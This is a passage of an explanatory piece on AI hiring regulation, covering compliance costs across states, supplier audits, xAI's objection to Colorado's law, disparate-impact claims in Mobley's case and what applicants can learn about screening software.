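Employers complain about the cost of complying with different rules in each place. A chain with branches in New York, Illinois and Colorado needs three kinds of notice and one audit, and the contents of two of the notices are not settled. The burden is heaviest for small chains, which are the least likely to employ a lawyer. Putting more of the duties on suppliers would help. If an audit cost $60,000, Humanly could spread the cost over 120 customers at $500 each, although it would have to report the results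 for each kind of job for the audit to be of much use.

xAI's objection is more fundamental. It argued that Colorado's first law forced developers to build the state's views about equality into their products, because they would have to avoid unequal results as well as unequal treatment. A supplier worried about lawsuits might indeed adjust its scores until every group passed at the same rate, whether or not the scores then predicted good work. But disparate-impact law does not require equal results, because an employer can defend a test with a gap as job-related.

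Supporters of the rules argue that applicants cannot protect themselves, because an applicant with a low score may not know that a score exists. The charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, asked the court to keep disparate-impact claims available in Mobley's case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Without such claims, an older applicant would have to prove intentional discrimination, which is close to impossible when the decision came from a model that nobody designed to consider age.

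If the restaurant chain tells such an applicant that it uses AI, she can agree or look for another job, but she still cannot tell whether the software works. Selection rates for each job would help her more, and New York's audit comes closest to providing them. None of these local rules covers people who never saw the job post. The Dutch and French decisions on Meta's job ads addressed that problem, but only for paid advertising.
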